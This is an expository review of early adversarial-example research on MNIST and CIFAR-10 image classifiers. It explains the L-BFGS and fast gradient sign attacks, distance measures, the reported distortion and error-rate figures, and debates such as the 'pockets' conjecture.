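# Measuring adversarial robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2014 to 2016

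## Datasets, networks and distance measures

An adversarial example is an input with a small change deliberately chosen to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers measured how easily image classifiers fail in this way, mostly on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs).

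In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained a neural network that labels 99.5% of MNIST's test digits correctly. They then took the first image of each digit in the dataset and, for each of the nine wrong labels, computed a slightly changed copy that the network would give that label. The handwritten 1, for example, has one copy that the network labels 7 and another that it labels 3. Almost all of the ninety altered images look the same as the originals to a person.

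### From spam filters to neural networks

Attacks on classifiers predate 2014. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam detectors by changing the text of emails. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's history, treats the common start date of 2014 as a misconception and points to a 2007 workshop on the subject. Serban and colleagues note that the early spam attacks could alter every character of a message, whereas later work on neural networks sought the smallest possible changes. The later work therefore needed a way to measure the size of a change.

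The main steps up to the end of 2016 were these:

- December 2013: Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found misclassified near-copies of images with a slow numerical search and coined the term "adversarial examples".
- December 2014: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It was cheap enough that they could train networks on the results.
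- November 2015: Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave a faster way to approximate the smallest change that alters a label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an attack that changes few pixels. Papernot's group also proposed defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that stopped the attacks then in use.
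- 2016: Kurakin and colleagues split the single FGSM step into many smaller ones, and Papernot's group attacked models whose parameters they could not see, by way of a substitute model that they trained themselves.
- August 2016: Carlini and Wagner published three stronger attacks and broke defensive distillation with them, less than a year after its proposal.

### The two datasets

*The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) supplies 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. The digits were written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training set and the test set. The source images were pure black and white, and grey levels appeared only when the compilers resized the digits, which smoothed their edges. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the images "essentially binary",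 since each pixel records ink or no ink. A person can still read the digit after every pixel has moved by a quarter of the full range, which is the argument for counting 0.25 as a small change on MNIST. The argument does not apply to photographs, where the intermediate shades contain much of the information.

The first 5,000 images in the MNIST test set are cleaner and easier to classify than the last 5,000. An experiment that uses only the first 1,000, as one of the checks in Carlini and Wagner does, therefore draws only on the easier half.

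CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 3,072 values. Classifying these photographs is a good deal harder than classifying digits. Krizhevsky's baseline convolutional network misclassified 18% of the test photographs, or 11% when its training included artificially varied copies of the images.

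Small images suited the attacks of the time because the accurate attacks were slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the 2013 search on a mid-2015 laptop without a graphics processor. It took more than 4 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a larger CIFAR-10 network. At those speeds, a full test set of 10,000 images takes over 11 hours on MNIST and nearly six days on CIFAR-10. They reported no time for this search on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and said the method does not scale. The ImageNet model that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 268,203 numbers per image, about 340 times as many as an MNIST digit. Having only ten classes also helped, because an attacker could try all nine wrong labels. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 labels to save time.

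### The networks

Six types of model recur in the measurements. The simplest, softmax regression, computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class. A fully connected network adds one or more hidden layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of the whole previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Researchers name these networks by their layer sizes, so a 100-100-10 network has two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs.

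LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits, is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, so a pattern such as a pen stroke produces the same response wherever it appears. Network-in-network (NIN) is a later convolutional design that replaces each simple filter with a tiny fully connected network. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) introduced maxout in *Maxout Networks* and designed it to work with dropout, which switches off random units during training. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so its response consists of straight pieces.

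Each unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with a stored centre and responds strongly only when the two are close. Far from every centre, a shallow RBF network assigns low confidence to every class, whereas the weighted sum used in the other networks keeps growing as the input moves further in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used this contrast to test their view that adversarial examples arise because ordinary networks behave too much like linear models.

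The networks also differ in how well they classify ordinary test images, and any attack result has to be read against that starting point.

| Network | Dataset | Error on unaltered test images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (light regularisation) | MNIST | 7.4% | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Fully connected, 100-100-10 | MNIST | 1.64% | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Fully connected, 500-150-10 | MNIST | 1.7% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
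| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| Maxout with dropout | MNIST | 0.94% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| 1,000 RBF units and a linear classifier | MNIST | 3.6% | LeCun and colleagues |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 0.5% | Carlini and Wagner |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| Network-in-network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
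| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 20% | Carlini and Wagner |

The last network reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the 2016 best of about 95%. Carlini and Wagner kept its design only because the defence they wanted to test had used it.

### Logits, softmax, loss and gradient

The final layer of a typical classifier produces one score per class. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

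$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, and that probability is the model's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and they level off quickly as those differences grow. With two classes, a difference of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3% and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%, so nearly identical confidences can come from very different logits.

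The loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ classifies image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

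An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. It has one entry per pixel value, so 784 entries for an MNIST digit. A positive entry means that raising the pixel's value raises the loss, and the larger the entry's magnitude, the more strongly the loss responds. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, gives the input gradient with little extra computation, provided the attacker has the model's parameters (a white-box attack). The gradient is reliable only near the input where it is computed. FGSM still uses a single gradient for the whole distance, while slower attacks recompute it after every small step.

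### Measuring the size of a change

Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $n$ for the number of pixel values. Four measures appear in the early papers:

- L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is.
- L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$.
- L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. The perturbation size ε in an FGSM test is a limit on this distance.
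- Average distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 / n}$, averaged over images. For one image it equals the L2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

L0 and L∞ can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, turning one MNIST pixel from white to black and shifting all 784 pixels by 0.036 have about the same L2 distance, but the single-pixel change is tiny by L0 and as large as possible by L∞.

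| Change to an MNIST image (pixels from 0 to 1) | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from white to black | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Every pixel by 0.036 | 784 | 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Every pixel by 0.25 | 784 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On MNIST, average distortion is converted to L2 distance by multiplying by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.058 for their 100-100-10 network, which is an L2 distance of 0.058 × 28 = 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with every pixel moving by 0.25, which is an L2 distance of 0.25 × 28 = 7.0, or slightly less if the pixels are then clipped to the valid range. Both perturbations are called "small", but the second is more than four times as long as the first, mostly because Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that caused a misclassification,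 while Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size in advance. Comparing an average distortion with an L2 distance without converting causes a larger error, a factor of 28.

L2 distance and root-mean-square distance are easy to confuse because the papers themselves mix their names and symbols. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 distance as "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula doesn't divide by $n$. Szegedy and colleagues rescale some perturbations to a root-mean-square distortion of 0.1, using a formula that contains the symbol for L2 length. Taken literally, the formula would shrink those perturbations to a distortion of about 0.004, so the symbol must stand for the root-mean-square.

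CIFAR-10 further complicates comparisons of distance. Each image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by ε gives an L2 distance of about 55ε, about twice the distance on MNIST. L0 counts depend on whether a pixel with three changed colour values counts once, as Carlini and Wagner prefer, or three times, as in the pixel-changing attack of Papernot and colleagues. Pixel scales also vary. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed CIFAR-10 to give its values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to full brightness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the L2 length of the perturbation by the L2 length of the image. Their figures are the same whether pixels run to 1 or to 255, but converting them to L2 distances requires the lengths of the images.

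None of these distances measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, though they use three of them. Using a distance assumes that the correct label has not changed, and that assumption fails if the change to the image is large enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled and tripled a perturbation that made a network label a 1 as a 7. They concluded that enlarging such perturbations can actually turn one digit into another, in which case the network's answer is no longer an error.

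### Smallest distance and error rate

One can ask how far an image must move before its label changes. For a classifier $\hat{k}$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define this as

$$\Delta(x; \hat{k}) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

and average it over the test set after dividing by each image's length. Or one can fix a perturbation size and ask what share of images the model then misclassifies, which is the adversarial error rate. If the true smallest distance of every image were known, in the same units, the error rate at any size would follow from it: it would be the share of images whose smallest distance is no greater than that size. The reverse does not hold for a single error rate, and an average distance does not reveal whether a few images are very fragile or all of them moderately so. Images that the model already gets wrong also need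 a rule. Carlini and Wagner point out that a classifier with 80% accuracy needs no change at all in 20% of cases if any wrong label will do, and those zeros pull the average down.

In practice, nobody could compute the true smallest distance for these networks. An attack finds a change that causes a misclassification, but a better attack may find a smaller one. The distance found by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the smallest distance, and the error rate it produces is a lower bound on the error rate an attacker could achieve at the same perturbation size.

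## The smallest distortion that changes the label

Szegedy and colleagues measured how far an image has to move before a network gives it a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a target label $l$, they posed the problem as

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

The perturbation $r$ has one entry per pixel value. The condition $f(x+r) = l$ makes this a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong class. The condition on $x+r$ keeps every pixel within the valid range, so the result is still an image. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, could solve the problem for each of the nine wrong digits and keep the smallest perturbation.

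### The L-BFGS attack

A numerical search cannot easily use the condition $f(x+r) = l$. The label stays the same as the image moves and then switches abruptly, so it gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with the loss for the target label, which falls smoothly as the network's probability for that label rises:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

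The first term penalises long perturbations, the second penalises a low probability for the target, and the number $c$ sets the balance between them. The attack then works like this:

1. Fix a value of $c$.
2. Minimise the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimisation algorithm. At each step L-BFGS computes the gradient and uses the positions and gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the gradient is changing, which lets it choose a better direction than the gradient alone would give. The box constraint keeps each pixel between 0 and 1.
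3. Check whether the network now gives the image the target label.
4. Change $c$ and repeat, to find the value at which the attack only just succeeds.

The published last step is to find the smallest $c$ that works. With the formula as printed, this can't give the shortest perturbation. Because $c$ multiplies the length, a smaller $c$ penalizes length less and allows longer perturbations, so the search should look for the largest $c$ that still works. The instruction would be right if $c$ multiplied the loss instead. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), prints the same formula and describes trying increasingly large values of $c$ until the attack succeeds, followed by a binary search, which also makes sense only if $c$ multiplies the loss. Anyone who reimplements the attack has to resolve this inconsistency, and their choice affects the distances they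 measure.

Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. A convex function has a single valley, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point wherever it starts. The loss of softmax regression is convex in the pixel values. In a network with hidden layers, the loss can have many valleys, and L-BFGS stops in one while a shorter perturbation may lie in another. The distance it finds is therefore only an upper bound, and the attack does not show how far this is above the true minimum.

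Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a bound from the other side. Each layer of a network can lengthen a change to its input by at most some factor, which one can compute from the layer's weights. The product $L$ of these factors limits the whole network:

$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's output. If $L$ is small, a short perturbation cannot move the logits far enough to change the label. They computed the factors for an ImageNet network with eight layers, not for their MNIST models. The factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. If the two highest logits differ by 10, this bound rules out only perturbations with an L2 length below about 0.00001. A guarantee that weak says almost nothing about the true minimum, and Szegedy and colleagues themselves point out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

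### Six MNIST models

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six models and reported the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. Three are softmax regressions with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. Two are fully connected networks with sigmoid units, which map each weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The last is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with a softmax classifier on top of its 400 hidden units. Training the classifier did not change those hidden units.

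| Model | Training error | Test error | Average distortion | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Softmax, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Softmax, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, 100-100-10 | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, 200-200-10 | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

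The L2 distances are the average distortions multiplied by 28. The attack continues until it succeeds, so the adversarial error rate is 100% in every row and only the distortion distinguishes the models.

A more accurate model does not necessarily need a larger distortion to change its label. The two sigmoid networks make about a fifth as many test errors as the softmax model with the lightest weight decay, yet almost the same distortion changes their labels. The model that needs the largest distortion is the least accurate of the six. Softmax regression has no hidden layers and is also vulnerable, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

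For softmax regression one can write down the distance to the boundary between two classes $i$ and $j$. With logits $z_i$ and $z_j$ and weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, it is

$$d = \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}$$

if the limits on pixel values are ignored. Halving every weight and every constant term in the model halves the top and the bottom of this fraction and leaves the distance unchanged. Heavier weight decay must therefore have increased the distances by changing the pattern of the weights, and shrinking them would not have been enough.

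Szegedy and colleagues do not state which wrong label they targeted on MNIST. This choice affects the average distortion, because the nearest wrong label would give smaller distances than a random one. They also do not explain how they counted images that a model already got wrong. The softmax model with $\lambda = 1$ misclassifies 21.2% of its training images before any attack. If those images entered the average as zeros, the distortion for the rest would average about 0.18, not 0.14.

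Szegedy and colleagues ran a second experiment that gives some idea of how much the figures vary when the same group repeats a measurement. They split the training set into two halves of 30,000 images, trained a 100-100-10 network on each, and attacked both networks on test images. The average distortions were 0.062 and 0.058. For a larger network with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, the average was 0.059.

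Photographs needed far less change per pixel than MNIST digits. For AlexNet, an ImageNet network, Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images, about a ninth of the average for their 100-100-10 network. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) also found larger and more visible distortions on MNIST than on ImageNet.

### Comparison with random noise

Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images to check that the direction of the adversarial change mattered as well as its size. The standard deviation of the noise is also its average distortion, so one can compare it directly with the distortion of the adversarial change.

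| Model | Error without noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Softmax, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Softmax, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid network, 100-100-10 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Sigmoid network, 200-200-10 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either sigmoid network, although it is larger than the perturbations that made both networks wrong on every image. Noise about five times as large as those perturbations caused errors on at most 5% of images. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits that a person can hardly read, with noise of standard deviation 1. Accuracy on these was still 51%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

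Geometry accounts for much of this. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an L2 distance $d$. An attack that moves straight towards it needs a perturbation of length $d$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $28\sigma$ on MNIST, but only the part perpendicular to the boundary brings the image any closer, and that part is typically only about $\sigma$ long. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argue that training on random noise is an inefficient protection because the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero.

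For the 100-100-10 network, $d$ averages 1.6. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 would have to deviate by 16 standard deviations to cross a flat boundary at that distance, which in practice never happens. Noise with standard deviation 1 would cross it about 5% of the time. The measured error was much higher, at 49%, but this estimate ignores that some images lie closer to a boundary than average, that each image has nine wrong labels around it, and that real boundaries can curve.

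### The first figure for a convolutional network

Szegedy and colleagues had no results for convolutional networks on MNIST. A year later, Gu and Rigazio (2014) reported a result for one in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, as the baseline for their proposed defence. Their fully connected networks used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax layer.

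| Network | Test error | Error under attack | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, 100-100-10 | 1.77% | 99.9% | 0.084 |
| ReLU network, 200-200-10 | 1.65% | 99.9% | 0.087 |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 2.0% | 99.6% | 0.098 |
| Convolutional network | 0.90% | 100% | 0.095 |

The convolutional network makes about half as many test errors as the ReLU networks, but changing its predicted label takes perturbations only about a tenth larger.

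To save time, Gu and Rigazio chose one value of $c$ per model instead of searching for a separate value for each image. They used the value that gave the smallest total perturbation length over a large set of images while keeping the error rate above 99%. A single value has to work even for the images that are hardest to get misclassified, so the others receive longer perturbations than they need. This shortcut should therefore give a higher average perturbation length than a search on each image, even on the same network.

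Gu and Rigazio's printed formula for distortion is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2$, the mean squared change, without the square root that Szegedy and colleagues use. If the reported values follow this formula, a value of 0.084 means a root-mean-square change of 0.29 and an L2 distance of 8.1, five times what Szegedy and colleagues found for a network of the same size. If the values are already root-mean-square figures, 0.084 corresponds to an L2 distance of 2.4. The second reading is almost certainly correct, because a later replication whose formula includes the root obtained nearly the same numbers for networks of the same sizes.

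### A replication in 2024

Bell (2024) replicated the measurement in a doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*. Bell attacked a 200-200-10 network with L-BFGS and measured an average distortion of 0.089 over 900 adversarial examples, 37% higher than the original 0.065. For comparison, the average distortions for the two 100-100-10 networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on different halves of the data differed by only 7%.

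Bell also rebuilt part of the original table with 300 adversarial examples per network. *Persistent Classification* (2024) comes from the same work and includes the rebuilt table, so the two are not separate confirmations.

| Model | Szegedy and colleagues | Gu and Rigazio | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 0.062 | – | 0.123 |
| Softmax, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.10 | – | 0.178 |
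| Softmax, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.14 | – | 0.278 |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 0.086 | 0.098 | – |
| Convolutional networks | – | 0.095 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

In both tables, heavier weight decay goes with larger distortions, but the tables point to different answers on whether hidden layers make a classifier more fragile. The lightly regularised softmax model needs slightly smaller perturbations than the 200-200-10 network in the original table, but 41% larger ones in Bell's.

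Szegedy and colleagues used sigmoid units and trained their models until convergence, while Bell trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, usually 21, and defined weight decay with a different formula. Bell's 200-200-10 network had a test error of 2.4%, compared with 1.54% for the original. Bell's results closely match those of Gu and Rigazio on the two fully connected networks, which might suggest that ReLU units explain the higher figures there. But ReLU units can hardly explain the gap for the softmax models, which is the largest, because those models have no hidden units.

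The same table also reports *persistence*, the largest amount of Gaussian noise at which at least 70% of an image's noisy copies keep its label. For the three softmax models, the adversarial examples had average persistences of 1.68, 4.25 and 12.22, all higher than for ordinary images. *Persistent Classification* attributes this stability to the large distortion that a successful attack on such models requires. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the geometry of a linear model, where each class occupies a region with flat sides. If an attack stopped just inside such a region, even weak noise would push about half of the copies back out, and persistence would be close to zero. The high values suggest that the perturbed images lay well beyond the boundary and that smaller perturbations would have worked. So at least part of the doubling for softmax models probably comes from a search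 that stopped too late.

### The "pockets" conjecture

For every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a near-copy that the network misclassified, even when the network got fewer than 2% of new images wrong. To explain this, they suggested that adversarial examples form "pockets" in the space of images. These pockets would be so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, but dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies close to nearly every test image. A number picked at random from the number line has zero probability of being rational, but every point on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Szegedy and colleagues added that they did not understand how often adversarial examples occur and left the question to future research.

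The analogy cannot be literally true of an ordinary network, because its logits change continuously with the pixels. If one class has strictly the highest logit for an image, it also has the highest logit for all sufficiently similar images. *Persistent Classification* states more generally that the set of outputs for which a single class scores highest is open. Every adversarial example of this kind therefore has a small ball of others around it, and the conjecture becomes a claim that these regions are very small.

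The distortion measurements could not test that claim. L-BFGS returns one point for each image and target label, which is not enough to determine how far the region around that point extends. In the noise comparison, random changes rarely reached the region, but the flat-boundary calculation predicts the same result even if everything beyond the boundary is adversarial, which would be half of the space.

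Later work examined the regions around adversarial examples more directly. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* tested whether they are isolated or fill dense regions by adding small random perturbations to them. Gu and Rigazio initially assumed that the regions were small and that added noise would move an image out of them. In their convolutional network, noise of 0.1 on the input and hidden layers restored the correct label for just over 35% of adversarial examples, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Most stayed misclassified, so Gu and Rigazio concluded that the regions were relatively large and continuous.

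Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the conjecture. They moved an image of a 4 along the direction chosen by FGSM and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide, unbroken range of distances. In their view, the direction of the change matters far more than the exact point, and almost any sufficiently large step in a harmful direction will cause an error. They also argued from transfer, the tendency of other models to misclassify the same adversarial examples. If each model's errors lay in tiny, precisely located pockets, there would be little reason to expect different models' pockets to coincide. The experiment with the 4 covers only one image and one line through a 784-dimensional space, so it shows that a region can be long in one direction but not how wide it is in the others.

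The persistence figures from 2024 differ by architecture. In the 100-100-10 network, adversarial examples were nearly as stable under noise as ordinary images, with an average persistence of 0.56 compared with 0.65. In the nine convolutional networks, adversarial examples averaged at most 0.1, while ordinary images averaged at least 0.35. Persistence depends on both the width of a region and how far inside it the attack ends, so the lower figures could mean either that the adversarial regions of convolutional networks are much narrower or that the attack stopped closer to the boundary on those networks.

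## Error rate at a fixed perturbation size

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the adversarial error rate at a fixed perturbation size ε instead of searching for the smallest distortion. Their attack, FGSM, follows from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

### From the linear argument to FGSM

The argument starts with the precision of the input. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. A linear model can change its answer all the same. Its activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes that sum by $w^\top \eta$:

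$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no pixel may move by more than ε. The activation rises most if every pixel moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. This perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and a mean weight magnitude of $m$, it raises the activation by

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

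The limit on each pixel is the same for any image size, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ for weights of similar magnitude. Taking ε = 0.1 and $m$ = 0.05 as an example:

| Image | Inputs $n$ | Shift with matched signs | Typical shift with random signs |
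|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 15.4 | 0.28 |

In a two-class model that converts the activation to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 3.9 against the correct class lowers that class's probability from 95% to 27%, and a shift of 15.4 lowers it from 99.99% to 0.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography" because the model's response depends only on the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the image is much stronger.

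Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough for the same attack to work. Designers build ReLU and maxout units from straight pieces because such networks are easier to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where the response is nearly straight. Near an image $x$, one can therefore replace the loss with a linear approximation:

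$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

This is the earlier problem with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the best perturbation has the same form:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method runs backpropagation once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel by ε in that direction. A pixel that barely affects the loss therefore moves as far as the one that affects it most. This step is optimal when L∞ distance is limited, but if L2 distance were limited instead, the best step would be proportional to the gradient itself. The attack is untargeted because it only raises the loss for the correct label.

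### The exact case: 3s against 7s

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM involves no approximation. Label the classes $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let the model's probability for class 1 be $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the model is right, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$. The input gradient always points along $-y\,w$, so FGSM lowers the margin of every image by the same amount, $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weight magnitudes. No other perturbation within the limit can lower it further. The model therefore misclassifies the altered image exactly when

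$$y(w^\top x + b) < \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the worst perturbation of a given size for this model, so 99% is the true adversarial error rate at that size, provided that pixels may leave the range from 0 to 1. For neural networks, the FGSM error rate is only a lower bound on the true adversarial error rate.

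The attack adds one pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues thought a person would not recognise the pattern as related to the difference between the two digits. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disagreed. They subtracted the average 7 in the training set from the average 3 and got an image that resembles the model's weights. If they are right, the perturbation partly turns one digit into the other, and the model's response to it is less strange than it first appears.

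### The error rates of 2014

The other models in the 2014 paper classify all ten digits or the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A dash means Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the figure.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on unaltered images | Adversarial error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | – | 99.9% |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 0.88% | 97.5% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks, all attacked | MNIST | 0.25 | – | 91.1% |
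| The same ensemble, one member attacked | MNIST | 0.25 | – | 87.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 0.94% | 89.4% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | – | 55.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | – | 87.15% |

In the 2013 maxout paper, Goodfellow and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 test error of 11.68% for a convolutional maxout network trained without data augmentation. If the attacked network was about as accurate on unmodified images, FGSM raised its error rate by roughly 75 percentage points.

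With ten classes of about equal size, random guessing is wrong about 90% of the time. The maxout network's error rate of 89.4% corresponds to 1,060 correct answers on 10,000 test digits, where guessing would give about 1,000. Softmax regression, with an error rate of 99.9%, got only about 10 right. Guessing would get about a hundred times as many right, so the perturbation systematically drives the softmax model away from the correct label rather than just removing information about the digit.

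The maxout network's error rate was near 90%, about what a network would score by giving every image the same label. The rate therefore doesn't show that the network was guessing, and the network was very confident in its wrong answers. The 1,060 digits it still classified correctly may not be robust. FGSM uses only the best direction at the original image, but in a network with hidden layers that direction can change as the image is perturbed, so a different perturbation of the same size might have changed the label.

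Softmax regression gives the attack an easier task. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(w_j - w_y)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$ and $p_j$ the probability the model gives that class. Each term points towards one wrong class, and the most probable wrong class has the largest coefficient. The weight vectors stay the same wherever the image moves. Only the coefficients change, so a single step goes a long way towards the best attack. Part of the gap between 99.9% and 89.4% may therefore come from a less effective attack on the maxout network and not from greater robustness.

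The same caution applies even more to the RBF network. Its 55.4% error rate is the lowest in the table, but an RBF unit's response curves strongly with distance from its centre, so the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a long step. Goodfellow and colleagues put more weight on the network's low confidence in its wrong answers than on its error rate.

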